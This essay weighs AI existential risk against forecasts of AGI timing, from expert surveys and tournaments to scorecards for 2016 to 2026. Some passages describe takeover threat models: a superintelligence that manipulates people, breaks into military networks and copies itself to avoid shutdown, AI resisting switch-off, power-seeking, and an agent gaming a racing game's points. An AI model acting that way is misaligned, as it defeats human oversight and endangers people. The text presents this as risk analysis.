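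Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%, Carlsmith's estimate for 2070. If we were certain the systems would be possible by then, the first probability would become 100% and the result would rise to 7.9%. If we thought there was only a 10% chance, the result would fall to 0.8%. So a sceptic about dates can greatly reduce Carlsmith's figure for 2070 without giving any reason to think the systems would be safe.

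Later writers have been less specific about the date. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), the corresponding premise is only that the systems will be developed "in the not-too-distant future". Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne allow much more time in *AI Survival Stories*, where they consider a period of a few thousand years. They analyse the argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity, and examine how either premise might fail.

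A horizon of millennia makes missed dates almost irrelevant. Cappelen and his co-authors consider the objections that language models cannot learn to plan just by getting bigger, and that developers will run out of human data to train them on. They reply that these concerns may matter more for the next few decades than for the next few millennia. But the long horizon also weakens the practical conclusion, because if powerful AI is a thousand years away, Ng is probably right that people today can do little about it.

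### Calculating the risk by a given year

The distinction between whether a risk exists and how urgent it is can be put in a formula. Let *a*(*t*) be the probability that superintelligence first arrives in year *t*, and let *c*(*t*) be the probability of an existential catastrophe if it arrives in that year. The risk by year *T* is then

*R*(*T*) = Σ *a*(*t*) × *c*(*t*), added up over every year *t* from 1 to *T*.

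For simplicity, this counts a catastrophe in the year the system arrives, even if it would take longer.

Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% whenever superintelligence arrives, and that its chance of arriving is the same every year until it does. One forecaster's median arrival date is ten years from now, and another's is forty.

| | Median in 10 years | Median in 40 years |
|---|---|---|
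| Chance of arrival each year | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Risk over 10 years | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| Risk over 74 years (2026 to 2100) | 9.9% | 7.2% |

The first forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival within ten years, and 10% of that is 5%. Over 74 years, this forecaster considers arrival almost certain and the second gives it a 72% chance, so their totals are much closer.

The two forecasters' estimates of the risk over the next decade differ by a factor of about three. But they both think that a child born today faces a serious risk, and both totals approach 10% over a long enough time. To conclude that there is hardly any risk, someone would have to argue that *c* is tiny or that superintelligence will probably never arrive. Of Etzioni's respondents, 25% chose "never", but even a 25% chance of that would only reduce the long-run total from 10% to 7.5%.

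The formula can also be used to check claims about extinction within a decade, such as Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within ten years. If *c* is 10%, the risk can't exceed 10% even if superintelligence is certain to arrive in time. If there is a 50% chance that it arrives, *c* must be above 20%. Such an estimate therefore depends on an early date as well as a fairly high conditional risk. Ten years without superintelligence would be evidence against the early date but would provide very little evidence about *c*.

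### If extra time makes AI safer

The illustration assumes that the danger is the same whenever superintelligence arrives. Stephen McAleese, in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), thinks it falls as researchers make progress on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research lowers this by about one percentage point. On those numbers, alignment would take about fifty years to solve.

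McAleese calls the estimates very uncertain, but they change what the formula implies. Suppose *c* is 49% if superintelligence arrives next year and falls by one percentage point for each year after that until it reaches zero. With the same yearly chances of arrival as before, the total risk over all future years is about 36% for the forecaster with a ten-year median and about 16% for the one with a forty-year median. The date now has a large effect on the total risk as well as on when people face it. If Ng was right that superintelligence is far off, the risk would be lower, provided that somebody did the research in the meantime.

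Early research may also be less useful per year than late research. McAleese expects that as superintelligence gets closer, researchers will become more confident that the systems they experiment on resemble superintelligent ones. Someone working on the safety of expert systems in 1984 might have learned little that applies to neural networks. But later researchers may find that the easy discoveries have already been made, and some problems take a long time however many people work on them. McAleese guesses that these effects roughly cancel out, so he assumes steady progress.

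His model also counts the risk that delay adds. He separates risks that build up for as long as humanity is vulnerable, such as asteroid strikes, from a risk that comes with a particular event, such as the creation of superintelligence. A well-aligned superintelligence might protect people from many other dangers, so delaying it leaves them exposed for longer. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, McAleese puts the existential risk from all natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century. A year's delay would therefore add about 0.0001 percentage points of natural risk while removing one percentage point of AI risk. Delay would still reduce the total risk if nuclear war, at about 1 in 1,000 per century, were included.

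The best argument for hurrying is that advanced AI might protect humanity from other new technologies. If synthetic biology eventually lets almost anyone start a devastating pandemic, humanity might need advanced AI to survive. On McAleese's figures, delaying AI is worthwhile only while each year of delay adds less than about one percentage point to the other risks. He also warns of a hardware overhang, in which computers keep improving during a pause, so developers can make a sudden leap when it ends.

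Etzioni complained that warnings about AI ignore its benefits. Dafoe and Russell answered that nuclear engineers who study meltdowns are not forgetting about cheap electricity. They were right that benefits don't make a risk disappear. But a pause would postpone any reduction in medical errors or car accidents, so its supporters need to count those losses. They also need a rough idea of when superintelligence might arrive, because a one-year pause is likely to achieve more if superintelligence is close and researchers know which systems to study than if it is forty years away.

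### Waiting for warning signs

People could try to avoid the problem of dates by waiting for evidence that AGI is close. Etzioni later proposed several "canaries", named after the birds miners used to detect poisonous gas. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists them as programs that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test. The last category includes Winograd schemas, short puzzles that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. According to the post, Etzioni thought it would be too late by the time a machine passed the full Turing test.

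Waiting for such signs makes sense only if the time between the sign and AGI is longer than the time needed to prepare. This is Russell's subtraction again, starting from the warning. People also have to agree on the signs when they appear. They could reasonably dismiss pronoun puzzles as a test of general intelligence, as they did with chess after Deep Blue.

### How small a chance is enough?

The philosopher Richard Chappell tries to reduce the case for concern to as few assumptions as possible. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, he argues roughly as follows:

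1. Humanity will develop superintelligence eventually, and we should allow at least a 1% chance that it happens within five years.
2. The stakes are so high that we can't be confident humanity would long survive it.
3. Even if AI improves gradually, people could gradually lose power to it.
4. We should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment, and a 1% chance of developing such a technology within a decade is enough to make the risk credible.

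He concludes that AI risk warrants urgent research and precautions, though he leaves open which ones. This argument contains a date, but no ordinary missed forecast could refute it, because a person could be 99% sure that superintelligence is more than five years away and still accept every premise.

These are chances of arrival, so the chance of a catastrophe is lower. If *c* is 10%, a 1% chance of arrival within a decade means a risk of one in a thousand, which is about a hundred times the natural risk that McAleese takes from Ord. In a world of eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is about eight million. Whether governments should treat a small chance of extinction like a certain loss of that size is a separate question, but they already spend money on preventing less likely disasters.

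A commenter on the post disputed the 1%. He argued that the chance in any given decade is far lower without specific evidence, and that today's language models provide none because they lack abilities AGI needs, such as recognising what they don't know and learning it efficiently. Chappell replied that superintelligence is much more likely in decades that follow surprising progress, when a fair number of experts think it may be close. The commenter answered by citing Ada Lovelace, who warned in 1843 against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's proposed computer could do. Computing seemed to be advancing quickly then, but the first general-purpose electronic computer was a century away.

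Chappell thought Lovelace could consistently have been about 99% confident that progress would stall while taking the remaining 1% seriously. This is probably the right answer to the historical example, since a single century of delay can't show that a 1% estimate was too high. But for the same reason, it is hard to see what evidence could show that. Another commenter pointed out that if a decade passes without AGI, someone who gave it a 2% chance and someone who gave it a 0.002% chance can both say they were right.

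The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar objection in a 2024 essay, arguing that estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting earlier fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from established physics. Nobody has comparable past events or an established theory for superintelligence, so these estimates are personal judgements. Carlsmith's estimate gives some support to this criticism. According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, he raised it from roughly 5% to more than 10% within about a year.

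Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that the estimates are unreliable is a good reason not to justify an expensive policy with a precise number. It is a weaker reply to Chappell, who asks only whether people can be confident that the chance is below 1%, because confidence in a very low number would be unreliable too. Neither argument counts against cheap precautions that would help under many different assumptions.

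### Claims that put the conditional risk near certainty

Yudkowsky and Soares take a much stronger position in their 2025 book. They think *c* is close to 100%, so they have little use for a date. They are right in principle that one can predict what will happen without knowing when. For example, anyone can predict that a beginner will lose to a chess grandmaster without knowing on which move. If they are right about *c*, the risk by any year is almost the same as the probability that someone has built superintelligence by then.

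Their claim still depends partly on time, because it concerns a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. If researchers learned how to control such systems, the claim would no longer apply. Time therefore matters to their argument in the same way as it does to McAleese's, which explains why they want to stop development rather than wait for it.

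They still have to show that *c* is so high, and critics can dispute that without mentioning dates. Many arguments for a high *c* rely on the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would seek power, because power is useful for achieving most goals. Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that artificial agents tend to behave this way. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the leading theorems don't establish what people concerned about existential risk need. Even if an idealised agent would usually keep its options open, that falls far short of showing that a real system would want to disempower humanity and be able to do it.

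LeCun objects that AI systems won't have an instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell replies that they don't need one, because a machine can't achieve its objective after someone has switched it off. Brookings regards AI systems as tools without purposes of their own, but accepts that goals can go wrong. It gives the example of an agent that was trained to collect points in a racing game and learned to go round in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race. This example makes it plausible that a system will pursue the wrong goal, but it isn't evidence that the system will try to take over.

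Others deny that "more intelligent than humans" means anything, since intelligence consists of many abilities. Russell answers that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than humans, but humans still decide whether chimpanzees survive. Cappelen and his co-authors add that AI may not need to be superintelligent to be dangerous. Millions of systems at roughly the human level could be dangerous if people put them in charge of much of the economy and many weapons.

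### Checkpoints

Other critics accept that superintelligence may come and may have bad goals, but think people would have many chances to stop it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. According to the argument, before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the economy, let it have access to terrible weapons and fail to turn it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent doomsday computer was "don't build one", and people could also intervene at each of the later steps.

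Blake Richards and his co-authors, whom Swoboda and colleagues cite, argue that AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and data centres, so a superintelligence would have reason to preserve humanity until machines could do all that work themselves. On this argument, people have until the economy is fully automated to change their minds.

Swoboda and colleagues answer that most of these checkpoints come too late. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, manipulate people into helping it, break into military networks and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to shut it down. They think the decision whether to build it is a more promising checkpoint, but warn that developers may not recognise a dangerous system in advance and may not agree to stop. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined.

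The reply is convincing if a superintelligence already exists. It is less convincing if AI improves slowly, because people would then deal with a long series of weaker systems, some of which would probably misbehave and get caught. Those failures could persuade governments to act, or help engineers fix the problem before a system became too powerful to stop. But this argument from slow progress only shows that people will have opportunities to intervene, and they could still miss all of them.

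Cappelen and his co-authors treat the same opportunities as layers of protection. Humanity survives if science hits a barrier, if people ban the research, if powerful systems have acceptable goals, or if people can reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Suppose each layer has a 50% chance of working when all the earlier ones have failed. The probability that all four fail is then one in sixteen, or about 6%. To get it below 1%, each layer would need a chance of about 70%. Cappelen and his co-authors think sceptics should have to defend that much confidence. Sceptics can fairly answer that the burden falls first on people who predict an unprecedented catastrophe to justify their numbers.

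### From AGI to superintelligence

The value of the checkpoints depends on how much time separates them. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra recalls that people used to argue about whether AGI was twenty years away or more than a century. Now, she writes, even many people who aren't very worried about extinction expect AGI within ten years or say that it is already here. She suspects the dispute is "still mostly about timelines", but now about the time between AGI and a world that AI has transformed.

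Cotra suggests measuring the gap by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, robots and spacecraft. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists in these fields. On the fast view, AI systems improve themselves beyond recognition within months, then produce centuries' worth of inventions in months, weeks or even days. On what researchers call the slow view, AI also has to automate physical work such as making chips, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra thinks most sceptics expect neither, and believe instead that automated research might speed up progress modestly or just stop it from slowing down.

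These expectations lead to very different policies. If a six-month lead in AI becomes a centuries-long lead in weapons, the first country to build AGI could dominate all the others, and a misaligned system could kill everyone. Slowing down would then give people time to adapt. If AGI only helps the economy keep growing at 2% a year, most of the checkpoints will still exist decades later.

Respondents to Bostrom's survey had already disagreed about this gap. Their median estimates were a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level machines within two years and a 75% chance that it would follow within thirty. Bostrom thought a short gap was more likely than they did. In the formula above, *a*(*t*) refers to the arrival of superintelligence, so using it to estimate the danger requires adding this gap to the date of AGI.

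Cotra's explanation shows how two people can agree that AGI will arrive in 2028 and disagree completely about whether to be afraid, though it doesn't cover every sceptic. Thorstad's criticism concerns what AI systems would want, and a very fast transition to a superintelligence with acceptable goals might not be a catastrophe. People who agree on a date may also mean different things by "AGI". Cotra observes that people with the shortest timelines are disproportionately likely to have a milder kind of AGI in mind, which makes the gap they expect between AGI and superintelligence look longer than it is. Someone who predicts AGI for next year may therefore expect superintelligence no sooner than someone with a stricter definition who predicts AGI for 2035.

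## 2016 to 2026: forecasts checked against results

The forecast collections that researchers tested before 2016 mixed answers to many questions, and most of the predicted dates were still in the future. Since then, AI Impacts has asked large groups of AI researchers the same question four times, which makes it much easier to see whether the predicted date moves later over time. Forecasters have also predicted smaller events that people could check within a few years, such as scores on particular tests.

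### The same question four times

Katja Grace of AI Impacts ran the first survey in 2016 and repeated it with colleagues in 2022, 2023 and December 2024. They asked people who had published at leading AI conferences when HLMI would be feasible, assuming no major disruption to science. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) gives the forecast dates from the first three surveys. AI Impacts published the fourth only in September 2026, and its figures below come from a Hungarian news article, Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

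| Survey | Researchers | 50% date for HLMI | Years ahead | Date if the wait were always 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2036 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2042 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2043 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2044 |

(Some reports give the 2022 date as 2059. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain in the preprint of the same paper that small changes to their code and data cleaning moved it by a year.)

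Between 2016 and 2024 the predicted date moved 19 years earlier, whereas the twenty-year claim implies it should have moved eight years later. The predicted wait fell by 27 years, eight from the passage of time and 19 from a change of opinion. Almost all of that change came after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Between 2016 and 2022 the date hardly moved, as one would expect if researchers had a fixed year in mind.

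The forecast wait for AI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in the latest survey. A critic who looked only at the latest survey would miss this change and could say that AI is about twenty years away, as usual.

Each researcher gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and her colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each set of three and averaged the curves. The dates given here are the years in which the average reached 50%, not the answers of the middle respondent. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement, so a difference of a year or two means little. The thirteen-year fall between 2022 and 2023 is harder to dismiss, because Grace and her colleagues tested it among the respondents who had received one form of the question and found that it was very unlikely to be chance.

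The people who reply may also differ from those who don't. For the fourth survey, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. If researchers who expect HLMI soon are more likely to reply, the survey's date for HLMI is too early. But researchers at the leading AI companies now publish less at these conferences, so the survey probably includes too few of them. They presumably expect HLMI sooner than most, so leaving them out would make the date too late.

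Portfolio.hu reports that the median survey respondent saw a 10% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was 18.3%. Respondents also estimated the chance of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems doing nearly all research make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer stayed at about an even chance in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although the forecast date of HLMI moved by 14 years over that period.

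### How the wording moves the date

In 2023, half of the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and the other half gave the probability of HLMI within set numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The first group put the 50% point in 2040, and the second put it in 2057. Grace and colleagues don't know which form of the question is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

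This weakens the case for quoting 2047 as what experts think. It explains much less of the change since 2022, because both surveys used both forms. Even the respondents who gave the later date in 2023 expected a shorter wait than the combined answer in 2022 implied.

The gap between HLMI and the full automation of labour is even larger. Slow adoption by employers should not explain it, because both questions included the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption", though some respondents may have ignored it. However, only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents also had to think about particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last that machines could do, and this may have made full automation seem harder. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap.

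On this second question, the date did recede for a while. It moved back 28 years in only six, from 2136 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in the 2022 survey. It then came forward to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in December 2024. Someone could therefore support either trend by quoting only two of these figures.

The writer Scott Alexander suggests in *Through a Glass Darkly* that such large effects arose because most respondents had no settled opinion to report. Many had spent their careers on problems such as computer vision or robot arms, and made up an answer when the survey arrived.

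### Milestones that came early

The surveys also asked about 32 narrower milestones, which Alexander graded as well as he could in 2023. One was writing simple Python code, for example to sort a list. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to do this in 2026, but it could by 2021. Those surveyed in 2022 expected it in 2025, although AI could already do it.

The 2016 forecasts did well overall. Of the milestones Alexander could score, six came earlier than the median forecast and six came later. Nine milestones came earlier than the 2022 forecasts and none came later, but this comparison is unfair to the 2022 group. Their earliest date for any milestone was 2024, so no milestone could have been late when Alexander wrote.

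There is better evidence that the researchers' forecasts were too slow. For eight of the nine milestones reached, they had put the chance of success so early at less than 10%. Even if each of the 32 milestones had a 10% chance of arriving by then, we would expect only about three. But these surprises were not independent. Three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT alone met five of the milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

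Alexander thinks that people often choose an interval that sounds reasonable: about three years for an easy problem, five to ten for a medium one and fifty for a hard one. He connects this with Platt's Law, named after the writer Charles Platt, the observation that forecasts always put transformative AI about thirty years away. Between 2016 and 2022, the researchers' dates moved by a median of three years, half as much as they would have if the researchers had kept the same intervals.

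The critics are half right about how researchers forecast small tasks. Researchers tend to say "in about five years", which is too early when the event is more than five years away and too late when it is closer. This habit made the forecasts of 2022 too late.

### Tournaments

Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy, which gives participants more reason to think about their answers. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned one on AI progress from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and are scored on accuracy. By June 2023, 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had clear answers. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress in the forecasts on these questions.

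Forecasters underestimated AI systems' scores on standard tests, but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and perhaps slightly overestimated the economic indicators. Prieto doubts that all of these are good measures of AI progress. For instance, one set of questions was about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

The forecasts were also not very accurate. About 70% of them scored better than an even spread of probability over the possible answers, but their average score was well below the average for similar questions on the site. When forecasters overestimated, they usually did so by a wide margin.

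The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a larger tournament in 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on shorter-term questions, mostly about politics and economics. They worked in teams for four months and wrote down their reasons. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes the tournament's definition of advanced AI, which required a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and learn a particular Atari game quickly. The median superforecaster expected this in 2060 and the median expert in 2046.

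The superforecasters also gave only a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI existed. The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Nobody can score these forecasts yet because none of their target dates has passed.

One can still check whether the forecasts are consistent with each other. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The same group gave a 3% chance that it would happen by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so at least some of them contradicted themselves. Superforecasters earned their reputation on other subjects, and their skill may not carry over to questions like these.

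### Todd's scorecard

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many readers accused him of believing the hype of AI executives. Eighteen months later, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared his and other people's forecasts with what had happened. Several of these forecasts come from an FRI panel he joined in August 2025.

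| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
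| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel on both tests, so most of the others missed by more. He concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that when these leaders said something would take six months, it took six to eighteen.

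He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as small, but if a score tends to double in a given period, that rise is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

Todd has an interest in this conclusion, because he writes a newsletter about AGI and the result defends an article that critics had attacked. He also chose which forecasts to compare. Two of the five rows above are test scores. Prieto had already found that people tend to underestimate these, and a high score doesn't show that a system is useful. The revenue figures are stronger evidence, because customers paid for the products. But Todd agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on economic growth or employment, as he and most other forecasters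 expected.

The largest errors were in mathematics. Todd reports that in the December 2024 survey, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem was about 2054. Such problems include the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved one of them. Mathematicians may need years to validate the result formally, so it is too early to score the forecast. If the proof is correct, the median forecast was about 28 years too late. Todd had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

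### Dates that came too soon

Some well-known forecasts of the same period were too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Both periods have passed, and hospitals still need radiologists. AI systems have learned to find many kinds of abnormality in scans, but radiologists also compare scans with patients' histories, advise other doctors and carry out procedures. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had been thinking only of reading images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The forecast failed for the profession as a whole, though it may still come true for reading images.

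In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, so by September of that year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a post from June 2026, says that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company accepted into its software in May 2026. The figure had been in the low single digits before February 2025. Eight months after the deadline, then, AI was apparently still short of 90% at a company that makes the AI and has every reason to use it. Amodei had not limited his forecast to Anthropic, and other companies had probably got less far. But the growth he predicted did happen, so this forecast was late rather than baseless. (The share of code is also a generous measure, since someone still has to decide what the program should do.)

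Driverless cars are a clearer failure. In April 2019 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it did not. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) that Tesla has only put on a facade of running a driverless service. By mid-2026 its taxis still had a human driver on board or following in another car. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, did carry passengers without anyone at the wheel in five major American cities in 2025, but this was later and on a smaller scale than Musk had forecast for Tesla.

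### AI 2027

The most detailed of the early forecasts is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the project, and Scott Alexander co-wrote the scenario. In it, AI systems take over programming early in 2027 and then most AI research, leading to superintelligence by the end of that year. In one of the two endings, the AI systems kill humanity around 2030.

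The title of *AI 2027* is misleading. Todd notes that the scenario described its authors' single most likely year, which was earlier than their median. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 45% later or never. The most likely single year is 2027, but the median is 2030. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when the scenario came out, and he had moved it to about 2030 by the end of 2025. Alexander is more cautious, and in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* he gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, defining AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

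The authors have since graded their scenario, estimating first that events were moving at about 65% of its pace, and later at about 75%. Todd puts the pace at 70–90%, which he thinks makes the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. At 65%, developments that take ten months in the scenario would take over fifteen. If the whole schedule stretched equally, superintelligence would arrive in about May 2029 at 65% of the pace, or about November 2028 at 75%.

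Revenue, at least, grew faster than in the scenario. The scenario had the largest AI company bringing in revenue at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic's rate was around $65 billion.

The good grades are self-assigned and cover only the less controversial part of the forecast. Most of the scenario's speed comes from AI systems that improve AI research in 2027, and nobody can extrapolate that speedup from revenue or test scores in 2026. The stretched dates above assume that the delay stays proportional. If AI helps research less than forecast, the last few steps could take far longer than the first.

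### A date that still recedes

Forecasts have moved both earlier and later. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the Metaculus median for the first "weakly general AI" moved from April 2027 to August 2028. The date moved about 16 months later in 11 months, so the predicted wait grew by about five months.

According to Hadshar, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was also 2028 on 31 October 2022. It moved earlier after ChatGPT's release, then returned to about 2028. The predicted wait fell from between five and six years to about two only because almost four years had passed.

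The change in the forecast may reflect the question's conditions more than forecasters' views about AI. One condition is that a system pass a kind of Turing test in front of judges, which someone has to organise. If forecasters decide that a suitable system might exist for a year before anyone runs the test, they will give a later date even if their view of the technology hasn't changed.

Metaculus also asks about a "first general AI system", which must answer expert questions on any subject, pass programming interviews and assemble a Lego set. In October 2022, the median forecast for its arrival was 2040. By July 2026, the median was October 2032, and it had hardly changed over the previous year.

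Sarma and colleagues think the general shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, on prediction platforms and in models based on computing power. The signal would be stronger if these methods were independent, but the people who answer surveys, bet on platforms and build models all saw ChatGPT in the same month, and many of them read each other's forecasts.

### How the sceptics did

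Brooks has kept one of the most careful forecasting records of any sceptic. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about driverless cars, robots, AI and space travel, and he has reviewed them every year since. He says they have held up well and that he was, if anything, a little too optimistic.

One of his best predictions was that between 2023 and 2027 people would agree on a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning. Large language models took that role in 2023, though he admits he did not know what the new thing would be. Language models are also deep neural networks, so a strict grader might count the prediction as only partly correct.

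Most of Brooks's predictions say that an event will come "no earlier than" some year. Such a forecast can fail only if the event happens before that year. Brooks was right that no American company would have driverless taxis in ten major cities before 2025, for example, but he would also have been right if nobody had ever built one. His record shows that he judged the speed of robotics much better than Musk did, but it is weaker evidence about when slower developments will eventually happen.

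Brooks also has to decide what counts as a driverless taxi service. He predicted in 2018 that no such service in a major American city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point before 2032. Waymo seems to offer that already, but *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* puts such cases in a category called "hemming and hawing", because Waymo's cars rely on people who can send them instructions remotely. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 gave some evidence that this matters, when many Waymo cars blocked junctions because they had stopped at dark traffic lights to wait for a human to confirm what to do. Still, someone who reads the prediction without his explanation would probably mark it wrong by at least six years. To his credit, Brooks now accepts taxis with remote help when judging his prediction that fifty cities will not have driverless taxis before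 2028, which makes that prediction more likely to fail.

Brooks has been less precise about AGI itself. In 2018 he told journalists that it "isn't coming any time soon" and that they should not come back in ten years to ask where it was. He also denied that AI was at a "sudden inflection point". The paper introducing the transformer had appeared the year before, and Brooks now names it as the key to the success of language models. His closest dated predictions cannot be confirmed for more than twenty years, because he does not expect a robot that seems as intelligent as a dog before 2048, or one that understands people as well as a six-year-old before 2050.

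Ed Zitron, a writer who often attacks the AI industry, has done worse. The programmer Dan Luu reviewed his record in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* because Zitron was the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu had seen. The review covers a November 2024 talk in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, no longer knew how to grow and were forcing AI into everything out of desperation. In 2025, revenue rose by 22% at Meta, 15% at Google's parent company and 17% at Microsoft. All three grew even faster in the first half of 2026.

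Zitron gave no date, so a defender could say that Meta is dying but has not died yet. Luu considers this reply but points out that Zitron argued the companies had already run out of ways to grow, and they plainly had not. The figures do not show that AI caused the growth or that the spending on it will pay off. They also have no bearing on AGI, since a company can prosper for decades without building it.

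Luu says he has no financial interest in AI beyond index funds and some small investments in start-ups. In 2022 he checked the predictions of well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, and found that most were wrong too.

Gary Marcus may have made a bigger mistake about mathematics. Todd reports that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee the recent progress, and that Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026. Marcus could still be right to doubt AI's reliability and common sense, because a system can be excellent at proofs and poor at other things.

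### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. A *Bloomberg* article on Insider.gr that month reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, hinted that the model might mark the start of the AGI era. If it does, several forecasts that sounded reckless a few years ago were about right, and the superforecasters' 1% for 2030 looks much too low.

Much of the argument concerned ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for Astra on the day of the release. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what stays in the model's context. OpenAI said Astra had "saturated" the test. The foundation, which uses the lower figure to compare models, said it was not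 claiming Astra was AGI. Marcus rejected the idea that Astra was AGI.

People can reasonably disagree about which score is fairer. Human players use their memory to solve the puzzles, so it may be fair to give a model better tools for remembering. But even a perfect score would show only that Astra can solve this kind of puzzle. Computers mastered chess without having general intelligence, which is a reason to be careful about inferring more from the score.

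Astra is certainly not HLMI, which must be able to do every task. Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to be 17 years away from doing the electrical wiring in a new house, and a language model cannot do that without a very capable robot. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter is less demanding, but the lack of large effects on employment is some evidence that Astra doesn't meet it either. This evidence isn't conclusive, since companies can take years to use a new technology well.

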